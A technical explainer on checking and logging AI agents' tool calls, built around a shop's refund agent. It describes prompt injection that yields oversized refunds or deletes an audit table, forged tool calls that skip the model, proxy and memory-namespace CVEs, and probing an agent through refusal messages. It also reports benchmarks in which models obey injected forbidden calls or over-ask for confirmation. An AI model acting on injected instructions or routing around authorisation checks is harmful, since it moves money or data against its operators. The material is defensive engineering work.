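# Secure-by-default authorisation and audit for AI agent tools

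## How an agent's tool call is run, authorised and recorded

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that reads the model's text and runs the tools it requests. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a payment API (an interface through which one program instructs another), a file system, a command line or a mail service. Here, authorisation means deciding whether a particular request may run, and audit means recording the decision and its result. A product is secure by default if both are switched on without the person who deploys it having to do anything.

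*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 primary sources, cites a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. Tools that take actions made up a growing share. A tool that pays out money can do much more harm than one that looks up the weather, so something has to decide, for each call, whether it should run.

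### One refund from start to finish

Suppose a shop has a support agent that answers customers' messages and can send money back to their accounts with a tool named `issue_refund`. The shop limits each refund to 100 pounds and allows refunds only to accounts on a list of verified customers. A customer writes that her kettle arrived broken and asks for her 60 pounds back.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, set out the loop that current agents run, and the refund follows it closely. The runtime, which is the program that hosts the model, waits for an event; here the event is the customer's message. It assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the conversation so far, any stored memory and a description of each available tool, and sends all of this to the model as a list of messages. The model returns its next output. If that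 output is a tool call, meaning a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, the runtime parses it. For the kettle it might look like this:

```json
{ "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": { "account": "C-1042", "amount_pence": 6000 } }
```

Those two lines are only text, and no money has moved yet. The dispatcher, the code that receives a tool call and runs the named tool, looks up `issue_refund` and passes it the arguments, and the tool instructs the payment provider to make the refund. The runtime appends the tool's result to the message list, and the model reads the whole list. This loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches its step limit, and then the customer gets her reply.

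In Pirch and colleagues' pseudocode for this loop, a single line parses the call and runs the tool, with nothing in between. Authorisation has to happen after the call is parsed and before the tool runs.

### The Model Context Protocol

The tool may be a function inside the agent's own program or a service on another machine. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect an agent to its tools. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). By May 2026, the US National Security Agency was describing it as the de facto standard for communication among AI-driven services in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). The project's main development kits are downloaded nearly half a billion times a month, according to the release announcement for the current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

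In the Model Context Protocol, an application (the host) runs one or more clients, each of which exchanges short structured messages with a server that offers tools. The client sends a `tools/list` request and receives each tool's name, its description and a schema (a formal statement of the arguments the tool accepts). When the model picks a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the name and arguments, and the server runs the tool and returns the result. The protocol has been stateless since the version of 28 July 2026, which means every request is self-contained (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture*, 2026).

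Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's page on tools, requires servers to validate all inputs and implement proper access controls, but only recommends that a human be able to deny a call. The protocol cannot enforce consent or tool safety, a limit that the specification acknowledges according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*. Whoever builds the hosts, clients and servers is responsible for both. If a shop uses MCP, we therefore know how its refund requests travel, but not whether anyone checks them.

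### Where a check and a record can go

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorisation as granting someone access. The payment provider authenticates the support agent by its key, which establishes who is calling but not whether that caller may send 6,000 pounds to a stranger. Surapani and colleagues point out that agents in general can present a valid token without having authority for the specific request. Audit is the keeping and reviewing of records from which somebody can later work out who asked for what, what the system decided and what happened.

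In a policy check, code outside the model decides whether to allow, refuse or hold a tool call. The enforcement point is where the software applies that decision and stops a refused call. It can be in several places, and the information available differs between them.

The nearest place for the check is inside the runtime, just before the dispatcher. Code there has access to the whole conversation and can know which customer has logged in, but it also sits beside the component that reads strangers' emails. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used open-source agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) and found that all four enforced file-access control at the same privilege level as they processed input. An attacker who compromises the input code in such a design may well compromise the check too.

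A gateway is a separate service through which the operator routes tool calls to check and record them. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes gateways easier to build, because each web request now carries the tool's name in a header that a gateway can read without opening the message body. To check the refund, the gateway also needs the amount, because the tool's name is the same for 60 pounds as for 6,000. A server can also have clients copy chosen arguments into headers, but MCP permits this only for whole numbers, text and true-or-false values, so the shop would have to express the amount in pence or as text. Otherwise the gateway has to open the body.

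The last place to check is the tool server, directly in front of the payment provider. A check there also catches callers that never went through the agent. This matters because some routes to a tool or its effect miss the policy check. Several flaws disclosed in 2026 were such routes, called bypass paths. However, the server tends to lack context. It receives an account number and an amount, but may receive nothing that identifies the customer in the conversation. A shop can check in more than one place.

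The audit trail needs two entries for each call that runs: an authorisation record written beforehand, showing what the check allowed and why, and an outcome record written afterwards, showing what happened. If the shop kept only the outcome record and the process crashed just after the provider sent the money, the shop would have paid a refund that its log did not contain.

Neither record can stop a tool call by itself. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise customer feedback. Text planted in the feedback leads the model to emit a database command that reads the table of users and then deletes a table named `audit_log`. A monitoring platform can record that command, but only after the agent has attempted it. Yuan and colleagues built a check that intercepts the call and suspends execution until it returns a decision to allow the call, block it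 or hold it for a human reviewer.

Saltzer and Schroeder considered whether reliable records might substitute for prevention. They compared the idea to a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock, where a thief can get the papers but the owner will see the damage. They doubted it would work on computers, because a clever attacker can repair the damage and alter the record of it. Even an accurate log helps only if someone can reverse the action. A shop that spots a wrong refund within the hour may recover the money, but it can't take back a customer list that its agent has sent to a stranger.

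### A request that carries no authority

Writing the shop's two rules into the prompt would not reliably enforce them, because only the model would apply them and text that arrives later could override them. Agents of the type that Pirch and colleagues studied usually do contain such security instructions.

That later text may contain a prompt injection, which is an instruction placed in material the model will read, such as an email, a web page or a tool's result, so that the model acts on it. For example, a customer could end her complaint by claiming that head office has approved a goodwill payment of 950 pounds. The model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's message in one list. All four agents in the study by Pirch and colleagues mixed trusted and untrusted text in this way. The model may then produce a well-formed call for 950 pounds.

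Surapani and colleagues classify this as an authorisation bypass, a variant of the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate powers uses them on behalf of someone who lacks them. They describe an inbox as both something the agent needs permission to read and a channel through which strangers send it instructions.

A tool call can be wrong even without an attacker. The model may misread 19.50 as 1,950 or pick the wrong account from a list of similar names. The dispatcher receives the same structure whether the cause was injection, model error or a kettle that really was broken, so a check that depended on telling these apart would be hard to make work.

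The working assumption is that the model's output is a request with no authority of its own. Yuan and colleagues treat the model as an untrusted component. Pirch and colleagues compare it to an untrusted user of an operating system, with tools as the system calls (the controlled entry points to the machine's privileged functions) and the runtime as the kernel that decides whether to allow them. Authority has to come from the shop's policy and from the customer's status as the verified owner of an account.

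A prompt injection could still trigger a refund of 90 pounds to a verified account that is due nothing, because that call satisfies both of the shop's rules. Two refunds of 75 pounds after a refusal of 150 would also satisfy them. MCP encourages such retries, since it advises clients to pass tool errors back to the model so that it can adjust its arguments and try again. Surapani and colleagues identify limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions as one of the field's main unresolved gaps.

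### Principles from the 1970s

Engineers faced a version of this problem half a century ago, with human programmers instead of models. The US Air Force wanted to share computers among people with different security clearances, and commissioned a study that assumed some of those users would be malicious. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user may do. The monitor had to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

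Anderson reasoned from the second requirement that if the operator suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. On this view, a nightly batch job that pays refunds without consulting the policy is a security component, even if its developers don't see it as one. Anderson's example was GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, which suspended its memory checks while running its own supervisor code. That code and its supporting software ran to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. The size requirement also explains why the policy check belongs outside the model, since people can fully test a comparison with 100 and a lookup in a list, but not a large language model.

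The concept assumes that something else has already authenticated the user and protected the communication lines. If the person typing does not own C-1042, a monitor that correctly finds C-1042 on the verified list is little help.

Three years later Saltzer and Schroeder published eight design principles for protection mechanisms, and three of them recur throughout work on agent tools.

The principle of fail-safe defaults, now called default deny, is to refuse access unless a rule permits it. The argument for it is that people notice a wrongly refused call more readily than a wrongly allowed one. If a shop forgets to permit a legitimate call, a customer complains the same day. If it instead keeps a list of forbidden calls and leaves one out, that call succeeds, and normal use may never reveal the mistake.

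Complete mediation requires an authority check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder extended it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, and they were suspicious of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. If the shop removed an account from the verified list on Tuesday, for example, such a system would still pay that account using an approval stored on Monday.

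Least privilege gives every program only the powers its job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. The support agent's payment key should be able to issue refunds but not run the payroll.

The two wrote that the principles "serve best as warnings". They saw a violation as a symptom of potential trouble and a reason to review the design carefully.

### When the check itself breaks

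Despite its name, the principle of fail-safe defaults mostly concerns calls that no rule mentions. What the system does when the policy check crashes or never answers is a separate choice. A system fails closed if it refuses the action when a security component errors, times out or is unreachable, and fails open if it lets the action proceed.

Suppose the service that holds the verified list stops responding just as the agent requests the 60 pounds for the kettle. A system that fails closed refuses the request, so a customer with a good claim has to wait. A system that fails open pays her, but it would also pay 6,000 pounds to anyone during the same outage. The same choice arises if the disk is full and the system cannot write the authorisation record to the audit log, in which case failing closed means no refund. A system can fail open because of one careless line of code, such as an error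 handler that logs the timeout and carries on.

Refusing tool calls can do harm, including to security. Saltzer and Schroeder counted preventing legitimate use as a security violation, alongside theft and alteration of information. Under a fail-closed design, anyone who can take down the policy service can stop every refund in the shop. A shop is probably still better off with late refunds than unchecked ones, but the right choice is less obvious for a tool that shuts a leaking gas valve.

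An agent framework is secure by default if its protections apply unless a developer turns them off. Two frameworks might both be able to check every call and fail closed, but have different defaults. In the first, the check and the log are on from installation, and a developer who wants unchecked refunds has to turn them off in the settings. The second runs any tool the developer registers, and its documentation offers the policy check as an option. If a shop installs the second framework without adding the check, its agent will be able to send 6,000 pounds to an unverified account. The shop's staff may believe they are protected because the framework's list of features includes a policy check. Audits of real frameworks' defaults have examined which of these two designs they resemble.

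## Checking every call and its arguments, with refusal as the default

The shop can restrict its support agent by choosing which tools the model sees. An agent that isn't given `issue_refund`, for example, can't request a refund. The shop can also check each request as it arrives and decide whether to allow a refund of that amount to that account. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) calls the first control capability gating and the second per-call authorisation. All three agent frameworks audited in the paper ship with capability gating but not per-call authorisation.

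A menu of tools cannot limit amounts. Once the support agent has `issue_refund`, only the tool's schema can stop a customer's email from leading to a refund of 6,000 pounds. The schema requires text for the account and a whole number for the amount, so a call to refund 600,000 pence to C-9999 is valid. The schema's author could add a maximum amount, but no data type can capture whether C-9999 is a verified account, because that depends on the shop's records at the time of the call. A runtime that accepts any well-formed call therefore lets the model authorise its own requests.

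### An audit of three frameworks

In June 2026 Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher, read the public source code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. Developers build agents with the first three, and the toolkit connects an agent to the payment company Stripe. The audit covered only whether ordinary code checks the actual argument values of a tool call before it runs, and refuses the call if the check fails. Each finding applies to particular commits, which are fixed snapshots of the code.

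| Framework | Version audited | What the default code does with a well-formed call |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain / LangGraph | commits 00ad96c / bdb323e | Finds the tool by name, usually validates the shape of the input, runs the tool |
| LlamaIndex | v0.14.23, commit 520aa4e | Confirms that the name exists, runs the tool with the model's arguments |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | commits 0b4961f and f54c9e6 | Applies a fixed list of permitted actions, forwards the model's amount, customer and other values |

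None of them checks argument values by default. LangChain has callbacks, which run a developer's code around a tool call, but a callback's return value does not reliably stop the call. A developer can add a step for human approval, but in LlamaIndex this step exists only if the tool's author wrote one. Stripe also lets the operator restrict what an agent's key can do, but a key that can issue refunds can still issue large ones.

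To show the gap in running code, Mellafe Zuvic built a simulated merchant with real LangChain tools and gave the dispatcher a fixed model output containing a call to change the merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's normal path made the change. A companion test on LlamaIndex had the same result.

The audit covered only public client code and tested no live service, so Stripe's remote servers may apply checks that do not appear in that code. Mellafe Zuvic does not claim to have found vulnerabilities, because the frameworks leave this check to the developer by design. The author also wrote the product that supplies the missing check, though this matters less than it would for a benchmark because anyone can inspect the same commits. Three projects are also a small sample, and their code will have changed since the audit.

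### The ScopeGate algorithm

Mellafe Zuvic's product, ScopeGate, is a small function between the model and the tools. It receives the proposed call, some trusted context from the runtime and the operator's policy, and it returns allow or deny. No model takes part. For the shop, the policy might contain this entry:

```json
{ "issue_refund": {
    "allowed_values": { "account": ["C-1042", "C-2210"] },
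    "ceiling_pence": 10000,
    "needs_idempotency_key": true } }
```

The function first checks scope by looking up the tool's name in the policy, and denies the call if the name is missing. This blocks misspelt variants and any tool that the model discovered while working. The function then requires the value of each argument that the policy constrains to be on the list of permitted values for that argument. If the tool moves money, the function next requires the amount to be a finite number between zero and the ceiling.

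The last requirement is an idempotency key, a unique label for one operation that lets a payment system detect a repeated request. The key must come from the trusted context, and the function denies the call if there is none. This limits the damage from an agent stuck in a loop, but the published algorithm only requires that a key exists, so the payment system still has to check whether the key has been used before.

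Here are two refunds from the previous section, the 60 pounds for the broken kettle and the 950 pounds that a customer claimed head office had approved:

| Stage | 60 pounds to C-1042 | 950 pounds to C-1042 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | `issue_refund` is in the policy | `issue_refund` is in the policy |
| Permitted values | C-1042 is on the list | C-1042 is on the list |
| Money ceiling | 6,000 is within 0 to 10,000 | 95,000 is not: deny |
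| Idempotency key | The runtime supplied one | Not reached |
| Result | Allow | Deny, with the reason "money" |

A call runs only if it passes every stage (default deny). If any stage throws an error, the function catches it and denies the call.

An early prototype failed open on one kind of amount. Computers' usual format for fractional numbers includes a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for results such as zero divided by zero. Every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN comes out false. A check that denies a payment when the amount exceeds the ceiling therefore never denies NaN:

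```python
if amount > ceiling: deny()                                    # lets NaN through
if not (isfinite(amount) and 0 <= amount <= ceiling): deny()   # stops NaN
```

The JSON standard has no such value, but Python's standard parser accepts one by default, so a model could put it in a call. Mellafe Zuvic found the bug with a set of hostile inputs, all of which the repaired version blocks. The corrected line applies default deny to arithmetic by allowing only amounts that meet a condition for approval, whereas the broken line allowed any amount that didn't meet a condition for refusal. The correction also blocks infinite amounts.

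### Facts the model must not supply

The gate checks the model's proposed call against the shop's data, and the check is worthless if the model can write to that data. Injected text can change the account in a call from the merchant's to the attacker's, but it can't change the list of verified accounts if that list comes from a source the model can't influence.

Mellafe Zuvic sets a strict version of this requirement, in which no part of the policy may derive from model output, even indirectly or during offline preparation, and the policy must stay fixed for the whole conversation. Suppose the support agent can also update customers' details, and a nightly job copies accounts from those details onto the verified list. An attacker who persuades the agent to save a new account on Monday can collect a refund on Tuesday, because the refund call will pass every stage of the gate.

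Two flaws disclosed in the summer of 2026 show how easily a security setting ends up among the arguments that the model fills in. Both were in the ready-made tools for Strands Agents, an open-source kit for building agents, and AWS published security bulletins on them.

AWS's *CVE-2026-18394* (31 July 2026) concerns a tool that makes web requests. An operator could attach a credential and list the hosts allowed to receive it. But the tool's schema also let the model set a `proxies` parameter, which routes the request through an intermediate server. A malicious web page could get the model to name the attacker's server as the proxy. The tool would then check the request's address against the approved hosts, find a match, attach the credential and send the request to the attacker's server first, with the credential in readable form.

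The check in that tool worked correctly on the argument it examined. ScopeGate's published algorithm has a similar limit, because it loops over the arguments the policy mentions. If the policy did not constrain `proxies`, the gate would not check it. The gate denies unknown tools by default, but not unknown arguments. A stricter gate would refuse any call containing an argument the policy does not name.

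AWS's *CVE-2026-19111* (2026) followed six days later and describes flaws in three tools that store an agent's memories. In deployments shared by several customers, the tools separated each customer's memories only by a namespace field, which the model filled in. A logged-in user could craft a prompt that made the agent use another customer's namespace, allowing the user to read, alter or delete that customer's memories or plant false ones. Standalone versions of two of the tools also exposed the database connection settings, so an attacker could redirect the memory to another database.

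Versions 0.8.2 and 0.8.3 of the package fix the flaws. AWS advised anyone who couldn't upgrade at once to set proxies through environment variables, which the model doesn't fill in, and to use the memory tools only where every request maps to one fixed namespace. The shop could handle refunds in a similar way. If customers log in before they chat, the runtime already knows whose account it is, so the developer can remove `account` from the schema and have the runtime insert it. The model then can't enter the wrong account, and the gate doesn't have to check that argument.

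### Telling the model to ask first

AWS's customer guidance page, *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*, calls prompt instructions alone insufficient. That includes instructing the model to seek approval before doing anything dangerous, which would be easier than checking every call. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measured how reliably such an instruction works.

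Jing, an independent researcher, published the study in September 2026. Its benchmark has 313 cases for an agent that runs commands on a Windows computer:

- 54 ordinary tasks
- 74 openly dangerous operations, such as deleting protected files
- 122 attacks that disguise a forbidden command, for instance by spelling a file's path differently
- 31 attacks that alter an action after approval or misuse the approval itself
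- 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file

Each case has a verdict, set in advance, that a sound policy should return. Jing ran the cases against eight variants of a protective layer, ranging from no protection to a full policy check with an operating-system sandbox. The sandbox accounts for much of the final gain.

For the prompt-only comparison, three models (claude-opus-5, deepseek-v4.1-flash and gpt-6-astra) received the same instruction to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model judged 150 of the cases five times, and 2,164 of the 2,250 attempted calls produced a readable decision. The models permitted dangerous operations in 349 of 447 decisions (78.1%), and 94.7% of the disguised attacks succeeded.

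A shop with staff on hand to answer approval requests should expect better figures than these. A model could answer that it would execute, ask or refuse, and Jing counts "ask" as execution in the headline results, assuming that an agent in an unattended system grants its own request. By this count gpt-6-astra permitted every dangerous operation, although it asked for approval in 32.7% of all its calls. The 78.1% may therefore include cases where a model asked for approval, as the prompt told it to, and nobody was there to answer.

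The models were also inconsistent. At temperature 0, the setting that should make a model's output most repeatable, five runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model. One model, deepseek-v4.1-flash, was also overcautious, asking for confirmation in 62.7% of its calls on harmless tasks. The sample contains only 30 distinct dangerous operations, and Jing designed both the benchmark and the system that scores best on it. Even so, the models' inconsistency makes them hard to defend as a control.

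A better model reduces the risk of forbidden calls but doesn't remove it. Mellafe Zuvic summarises a test of 27 models in which injected text presented a forbidden call as part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the call 60.3% of the time on average, and the 15 flagship models 18.9%. Gemini-3.1-pro-preview never attempted it, and gpt-4o-mini always did. These averages have no confidence intervals and come from one author's scenarios, but the models differ enough that a shop relying on its model to refuse such calls would have to retest whenever it switched to a cheaper one.

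A check written in code gives the same answer every time, but that answer can be wrong. In Jing's benchmark, 98.3% of the disguised attacks that could run succeeded without protection, and a gate that matched the text of commands only reduced this to 43.6%. Text matching can miss attacks because a Windows file has many valid names and a command can reach it through another program, such as Python. Code can compare a refund's two short fields exactly, but a shell command is itself a small program. Jing's design therefore also accepts actions in a structured form, with an operation from a fixed list and absolute paths, so that the gate doesn't have to interpret shell syntax.

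### Policy languages, and the rule nobody wrote

The shop can write its gate by hand while it has only two rules and one tool. If it had fifty tools, it would probably want a policy language, which lets staff write rules as separate text that an engine evaluates on each call.

Cedar is one such language. AWS's gateway for agent tools uses it to check every request. The gateway denies requests by default, and a rule that forbids a request always overrides one that permits it. Rules can depend on the caller's role, the tool's arguments or the time of day. The shop could forbid refunds to any account under investigation for fraud, and that rule would hold whatever permissions a colleague added later. AWS recommends first running new policies in a mode that logs decisions without enforcing them.

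Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a language with the same precedence. A call passes if no "forbid" rule matches it and at least one "allow" rule does. In their notation the shop's rule would look roughly like this:

```
allow issue_refund when {
  account in ["C-1042", "C-2210"],
  0 <= amount_pence and amount_pence <= 10000 }
```

A refund policy can stay the same for months, but a personal assistant needs different permissions for each task. In Progent, a language model drafts the policy from the user's request and revises it as tool results come in. Mellafe Zuvic would call this circular, because the injection that corrupts the call could also corrupt the policy. The May 2026 version of Progent addresses this with a solver, a program that can prove statements about all possible calls without trying each one. A revised policy takes effect automatically only if the solver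 proves that it allows no calls the old policy refused. Any other revision needs approval.

On AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection tests, Progent cut the rate of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. In those runs, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every request for new permissions, to imitate a careless user. This effectively turned off the solver's veto, so the result mostly reflects how well the model wrote and revised policies. The design also assumes that the user's own request is honest. That is a poor assumption for a shop that takes requests from the public, since a policy drafted from an attacker's message may well permit the attack. The shop would also need fixed policies, which Progent lets an operator write and whose prohibitions the drafted policies cannot override.

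Neither rule above would stop the two refunds of 75 pounds described in the previous section. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) addresses this with permissions that run out. Each permission has a quota, and the engine deducts from it before the tool runs and does not restore the amount if the tool fails. Agenra can also require that an argument came from a particular earlier step, and it rejects undeclared argument names. The enforcement core is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs about the code. The proofs cover how the core applies the rules, but not the Python code that translates policies and passes calls along, which must be trusted.

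Quotas make policies harder to edit. Suppose the shop has one permission for a single refund to account B, followed by one for a single refund to account A, and someone widens the B permission to cover either account. The engine counts each refund against the first permission that fits. If the agent refunds A first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer refund B. It could also refund A twice. Shivakumar and colleagues built a checker to certify that an edit keeps every legitimate workflow intact. On 51 revisions that they wrote themselves, it certified all 21 that did so and none of the 30 that broke a workflow. A certified edit can still be unsafe. For example, raising a quota preserves every old workflow but also permits a second payment.

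A proof cannot supply a rule that the operator left out. In one of Agenra's test tasks, an agent emails Alice the public fields of a private report. The original policy required the email's text to be classified as public, but unrelated public text also met that condition. When the researchers replayed calls captured from live models, the policy allowed five emails containing unrelated public text. A new rule about where the text came from blocked all five, but it checked only the last processing step. An attacker's text could still pass if the agent ran it through the same step, until another rule closed that gap.

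In the shop, the missing rule is the one that ties a refund to an order. Without it, the shop still pays out the undeserved 90 pounds, and neither Cedar nor Lean will flag the error. Default deny protects the shop if it forgets to write a rule for a tool, but not if it forgets a condition on a tool it has permitted. A log-only trial may not reveal the omission either, unless somebody attempts the attack while it runs. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which reviewed an earlier version of Progent, also judged hand-written policies error-prone, even with Progent's tools for checking them.

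### What a refusal should tell the agent

When Progent refuses a call, by default it gives the agent the reason and suggests trying other tools or arguments to continue the task. An agent that picked the wrong account by mistake can then correct itself, but an agent under an attacker's influence gets the same information.

ScopeGate, for example, checks the account before the amount and returns a different reason for each refusal. If the runtime passes those reasons on to the model, a stranger can request a million pounds for one account number after another. Any request refused because of the amount, rather than the account, reveals that the account is on the verified list. The stranger can use this to identify the shop's customers without transferring any money.

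*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes the general pattern. An attacker injects text instructing an agent to read a protected password file, and the policy check refuses the call. If the refusal is "permission denied" rather than "file not found", it reveals that the file exists, and the agent's next call can email that fact to the attacker. Defences that track data miss this because no data left the file. An attacker can also collect many refusals to map what a system protects, or pass the answer through a harmless tool such as a calculator to hide where it came from.

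Chinaei's remedy is to record each refusal as an event and treat the next tool call as possibly influenced by it. The prototype blocks that call. It caught the password-file example in a test of three hand-made scenarios, but Chinaei acknowledges that it will block harmless calls and miss an attacker who waits a few steps. Applied as written, the rule would also block the corrected call that Progent's message is meant to prompt.

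A simpler arrangement is probably enough for the shop. The agent can receive the refund limit if the shop already publishes it. For everything else, it gets the same refusal message, whether the account is unverified or does not exist, and the detailed reason goes into the audit log. Staff can then set an alarm for a sudden rise in refusals, as AWS recommends, and notice someone trying one account number after another. LlamaIndex's default would give staff little evidence of one kind of probe, because when a model requests a tool that does not exist, the framework returns an ordinary "not found" result to the model and raises no security event.

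## Paths that reach a tool without passing the policy check

A gate such as ScopeGate can refuse only the calls that reach it. The shop's gate stops the support agent from refunding 950 pounds, but if another part of the shop's software issues the same refund without going through the gate, the money is still paid out. For this reason, Anderson required that the reference monitor always be invoked, and developers can break that requirement without noticing.

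There are three kinds of bypass path. In a direct call, other code runs the tool's function and skips the wrapper that contains the check. In a forged call, someone other than the model supplies data in the form of a tool call, and the dispatcher runs it. In a substitute route, the agent produces the same effect without using the tool, for example through a command line.

### Direct calls

Developers often write the tool first and the check later. `issue_refund` starts as an ordinary function that instructs the payment provider. When the shop adds an agent, someone puts the check in the code that handles the model's requests, which seems the natural place for it:

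```python
def issue_refund(account, amount_pence):
    provider.refund(account, amount_pence)

def handle_tool_call(call, context):
    if not policy_allows(call.name, call.arguments, context):
        return "refused"
    return issue_refund(**call.arguments)

# added months later, for refunds that timed out
def retry_failed_refunds():
    for r in failed_refunds:
        issue_refund(r.account, r.amount_pence)    # no check
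```

The retry job sends payments without going through the handler, where the policy check runs. Tests of the agent don't reveal this, because the agent's own calls do go through the handler. Suppose the check allows a 60-pound refund for a kettle on Monday, but the payment provider times out, and overnight the shop removes the receiving account from its verified list. The retry job still pays the refund on Tuesday. If a colleague later adds refunds to the same queue by hand, the job will pay those too, without any policy check.

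Several other pieces of ordinary code end up in the same position:

- A nightly batch of goodwill payments involves no model, so its author has no obvious reason to call something named `handle_tool_call`.
- A sub-agent, which the main agent starts to do part of a task, has its own list of tools, and its developer may register the bare function on that list.
- A test calls the function directly so that it can run without a policy service. If the developers leave the test's entry point in the live system, anyone who finds it can pay refunds.
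- A session that resumes after a crash may start again just past the point where the check would have run, and rely on a decision from before the crash.

Agent frameworks make it easy to call tools directly. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) automatically wraps a Python function when a developer adds it to an agent's list of tools, according to the kit's *Function tools* documentation page. Any other code in the program can still call the original function. Strands Agents lets developers use a tool either by talking to the agent or by calling the tool as a method in code. A policy check in the conversation loop may therefore cover only the first.

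A framework's own hooks may not cover every way of running an agent. ADK lets developers attach a callback that runs before each tool, which is an obvious place for a policy check. The March 2026 release notes, *github google/adk-python v1.27.0*, list support for that callback in Live mode as a change, so a check placed there apparently didn't run in Live mode before. Google's Go version of ADK had a similar gap. According to *github google/adk-go v0.5.0*, that release added human confirmation for tools that arrive over MCP. Developers who had read that the kit supports confirmation might have assumed it already covered those tools.

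The repair is to move the check into the function that does the paying:

```python
def issue_refund(account, amount_pence, context):
    if not policy_allows("issue_refund", account, amount_pence, context):
        raise Refused()
    provider.refund(account, amount_pence)
```

The handler, the retry job and the nightly batch now all go through the same check, whether or not their developers thought about it. The handler should drop its own copy of the check. If the policy has quotas that run out, as in Agenra, checking one refund twice would deduct from the quota twice.

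Moving the check means deciding what authority the retry job acts under, because the check needs trusted context that the runtime supplies during a chat, and the job runs outside one. A reasonable rule might let the job repeat a refund that the gate has already approved, for the same amount and with the original idempotency key, as long as the account is still on the list. Labelling the job's context "system" and having the policy allow anything with that label would be easier, but it would restore the bypass path.

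The repair also protects only against forgetting the policy check. Any code in the same program can still call `provider.refund` directly, because the program holds the payment key. To prevent that, the shop has to move the key out of the program, for instance to a separate broker.

### Forged calls

Leaving `issue_refund` off the model's menu achieves nothing if the dispatcher will run tools that aren't on the menu. *The unauthorized tool call problem* (2026), from the AI company Answer.AI, describes this fault in the company's own libraries. A developer could show the model a short list of tools while giving the dispatcher a much larger collection of functions in which to look up names. That is a convenient arrangement when the tools run on the user's side. In the demonstration, a Claude Sonnet model received only GitHub's `list_issues` tool, but it called `get_me`, and the dispatcher ran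 it and returned the user's email address. Answer.AI has since fixed its libraries. The difference can be as small as which collection the dispatcher searches:

```python
tool = every_function[call.name]     # finds anything in the program
tool = offered_tools[call.name]      # fails for a tool the model was not given
```

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, co-founders of a company named Stealth, presented flaws in products from AWS, Google and Vercel that could be exploited without a model writing the tool call. They call the pattern CoreBreak. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the vulnerable software treated data shaped like a model's tool call as authoritative, and that on several attack paths the model never ran.

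When a runtime restarts after an interruption, it may find a tool call at the end of its message list that hasn't run yet, and the obvious next step is to run it. This is safe as long as only the runtime can write to the list. If a web page, another service or a shared database can also add to it, whoever writes the last entry may be able to choose the tool and its arguments. Labelling the entry as written by the model doesn't help, because whoever writes the entry can also write the label.

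Amazon Bedrock AgentCore includes a managed harness, a service that runs the agent loop for a customer. The harness did not check whether a tool call in the most recent message came from the model or from the caller, so it could run a caller's tool call directly. The attacker had to be an authenticated user of the interface that starts the loop, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), and could run only the tools that the customer had configured on that harness. AWS fixed the flaw on its own servers by 31 July 2026, so customers have nothing to install. The servers now reject any tool call that a caller supplies in the most recent message, before the request reaches the loop.

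A customer of the shop can already ask the agent for 6,000 pounds in words, but the model might refuse, as the system prompt instructs it to. A forged call runs without the model, which removes that chance of refusal. If the shop had written its 100-pound limit only in the prompt, a forged call for 6,000 pounds would have paid out. A check inside `issue_refund` would have blocked it. The attack also depends on how the shop's website handles input. If the site passes on only the text that customers type, and adds it to the conversation as text, customers have nowhere to put a forged call.

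AWS's *Security and access controls* warns that the server-side fix doesn't protect customers who deploy their own agent code on AgentCore Runtime without the harness, so they must reject these calls themselves. It also makes customers responsible for deciding which callers to trust, because anyone who passes authentication can reach all the tools on the harness through the model. Policies at AWS's gateway apply only to the tools that the gateway serves.

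Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) for Python had a flaw in resumable mode, an optional feature for continuing an interrupted run. An attacker who could submit user-authored events to an agent's session could put function calls in them. ADK accepted these calls without requiring that the model had written them, and could run any of the agent's registered tools, but no others. The flaw affected only applications whose developers had turned resumable mode on. Version 2.5.0, which Google released on 16 July 2026, rejects function calls in user-authored messages.

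The resumable-mode flaw has no CVE number (an identifier in the public catalogue of flaws). The researchers told The Hacker News that Google assigned one only to a related flaw, forged approvals, because that flaw affects the default configuration. OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* describes only forged approvals. A developer whose agent never asks for approval could read that entry, put off the upgrade and leave the resumable-mode flaw open.

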